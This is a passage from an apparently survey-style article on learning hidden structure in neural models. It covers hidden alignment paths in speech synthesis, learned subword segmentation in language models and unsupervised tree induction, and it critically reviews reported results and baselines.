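A gradient estimate from a single sample can still be far from the true gradient. Suppose two paths are equally likely at γ = 1, and the decoder gives the data a log probability of −100 with the first path and −102 with the second. The true gradient for the first path's score is 0.5, but REINFORCE returns −50 when it samples the first path and 51 when it samples the second. Subtracting the average, −101, from both log probabilities leaves the true gradient unchanged and makes both estimates exactly 0.5. Niu and colleagues recommend such techniques to remedy the high variance and slow convergence that REINFORCE can cause.

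### Synthetic speech and hand-marked timings

For text-to-speech, Niu and colleagues rebuilt FastSpeech2, a system that normally needs phoneme timings from a separate aligner, so that it learned the timings as hidden paths. They trained it on about ten hours of recordings by one speaker and compared 70 synthetic sentences with the originals. The table shows the spectral distortion, for which lower is better, with its standard deviation:

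| System | Alignment during training | Distortion | Relative processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech2 | discrete, from a separate aligner | 9.96 ± 1.01 | 3.87 |
| Tacotron2 | soft | 11.39 ± 1.95 | 6.07 |
| VAENAR-TTS | soft | 8.18 ± 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Glow-TTS | discrete | 8.58 ± 0.89 | 2.87 |
| Hidden paths | discrete | 8.49 ± 0.96 | 3.00 |

Niu and colleagues' system, which uses hidden paths, improved on FastSpeech2 without needing a separate aligner. Its advantage over Glow-TTS is far smaller than the variation between sentences. VAENAR-TTS, which uses soft alignments, had the lowest distortion and was nearly three times as fast. Niu and colleagues write that their system is faster than Glow-TTS, but it was slightly slower in their measurements.

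The singing test is only a demonstration. After training on Mandarin pop songs, the system generated singing whose timing closely resembled the originals in the two examples shown. However, it had received the original pitch curve along with the lyrics, and that curve already contains much of the timing information.

A third test compared the hidden paths with the hand-marked phonemes in TIMIT. The average error in phoneme duration was 2.92 frames in training and 3.93 at test time, when the system had only the phonemes and the length of the recording. Alignments with random edge scores had errors of 5.67 and 5.69. The paths therefore reflect some real timing, but random scores are a weak baseline. Giving every phoneme its typical duration would be a stronger one.

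The temperature γ had a moderate effect on test error. The error was lowest, at about 3.9, for γ between 0.67 and 1, and rose to 4.5 at γ = 0.33 and 4.4 at γ = 2.

### Hidden word pieces

Some recent language models learn a hidden segmentation without needing the path gradient. Language models usually read text in subwords, pieces that a separate program has fixed in advance. Meyer and Buys (2025), in *The Learning Dynamics of Subword Segmentation for Morphologically Diverse Languages*, instead train a model on the total probability of a text over all the ways of dividing its words. For the first k characters, this total is

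α(k) = the sum over j < k of α(j) · p( characters j+1 to k | characters 1 to j )

with α(0) = 1 and no piece crossing a word boundary. The word "dogs" alone has eight possible segmentations. The probability of each piece depends on the preceding characters, not on how the model divided them. No later layer receives the segmentation, so it cannot carry a fractional message, and the value gradient is enough for training. Afterward, the Viterbi algorithm extracts the most probable segmentation.

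Meyer and Buys compared the pieces with morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, in isiXhosa, Setswana and English. The pieces became more like morphemes during the first fifth of training. In isiXhosa, where a word can contain many morphemes, the model then began to cut words into smaller pieces. It found more true boundaries, such as the one in "um-ntu" (person), but also added more false ones.

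After further training to turn database entries into sentences, the isiXhosa model split personal names almost into single letters. This suited the task, since names contain no reusable morphemes. The model scored 19.5 BLEU, compared with 13.2 for the best models with fixed pieces, but training took about ten times as long.

In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, Meyer (2026) applied the method to English models trained on 10 million or 100 million words. The models' boundaries matched annotated morphemes much better than random boundaries would (an F1 of about 11.6 percent), but less well than those from Morfessor, a program designed to find morphemes (42.9 percent). One model split "jumping" into "jump-ing" and the other into "jumpi-ng". Some mistakes were unavoidable because pieces could have at most five letters, so "kitchen" had to be split.

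Although the learned pieces were imperfect morphemes, the model that fills in masked words averaged 53.7 percent with them on tests of linguistic and general knowledge after training on 100 million words, compared with 49.4 percent for the same design with fixed pieces. The advantage disappeared with only 10 million words of training text, and also when Meyer trained the models further on specific tasks. Learning the pieces took about five times as many GPU hours as using fixed ones.

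### Do hidden trees match human ones?

Trees are harder to recover, partly because a sentence can have several correct ones. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (Kemal and Lieck, 2026) trains a model to compress a sentence into one vector by repeatedly merging neighbors, and then reconstruct the sentence. A dynamic program scores every possible merge order. The sentences came from an artificial grammar with 19 words and had at most eight words each, so the researchers could check every tree.

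They compared three ways of choosing the vector for a span. The median share of test sentences with valid trees was 55 percent for a randomly sampled split with a straight-through gradient, 44 percent for an average over all splits, and 33 percent for the single best split. This seems to contradict Corro and Titov's finding that soft trees work better than straight-through estimation, but only the straight-through version used random noise, which may explain its advantage. The ranking is also uncertain because results varied widely across four groups of 24 models trained with the straight-through method. The group medians ranged from 24 to 55 percent, and individual models ranged from 1 to 100 percent.

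To get reliable results, Kemal and Lieck trained 24 models, selected the eight that agreed most with the others, and trained a new model on their combined trees. This final model produced valid trees for 93 percent of sentences on average, compared with 42 percent for a rule that always branches right. Only 49 percent matched the tree that had generated the sentence, mostly because 63 percent of the distinct sentences had more than one valid tree. The F1 score for individual phrases was 0.78 against the reference tree but 0.98 against the closest valid one, so a low match with annotation can understate what a model has learned.

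Kemal and Lieck cite results on Wall Street Journal sentences for DIORA, a 2019 model that averages over all splits. It reached an F1 of 55.7 percent, compared with 16.5 percent for right-branching trees, and its scores varied by only about half a point between runs. Soft averages can thus recover a good deal of grammar. DIORA also had a more direct training signal, because it predicted each word from the words around it.

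Newer models don't consistently do better. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, trained three designs three times each on about 100 million tokens of English. Every design produced noticeably different trees across runs on the same data. The phrases found by the most consistent one, GPST, matched a standard parser's with an F1 of only about 40 percent. GPST scored 72.4 percent on a test of English grammar, compared with 76.3 percent for an ordinary transformer without trees, and took almost three times as long to train.

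Arps and colleagues also trained the models on sequences of nested brackets, whose true structure is known. StructFormer, which feeds soft head probabilities into its attention layers, distinguished correct sequences from broken ones almost perfectly at the lengths it had trained on. But its most probable heads matched the true structure for only 3 to 17 percent of the brackets, because it had spread the probabilities almost evenly. The rest of the network had therefore solved the task without a meaningful tree.
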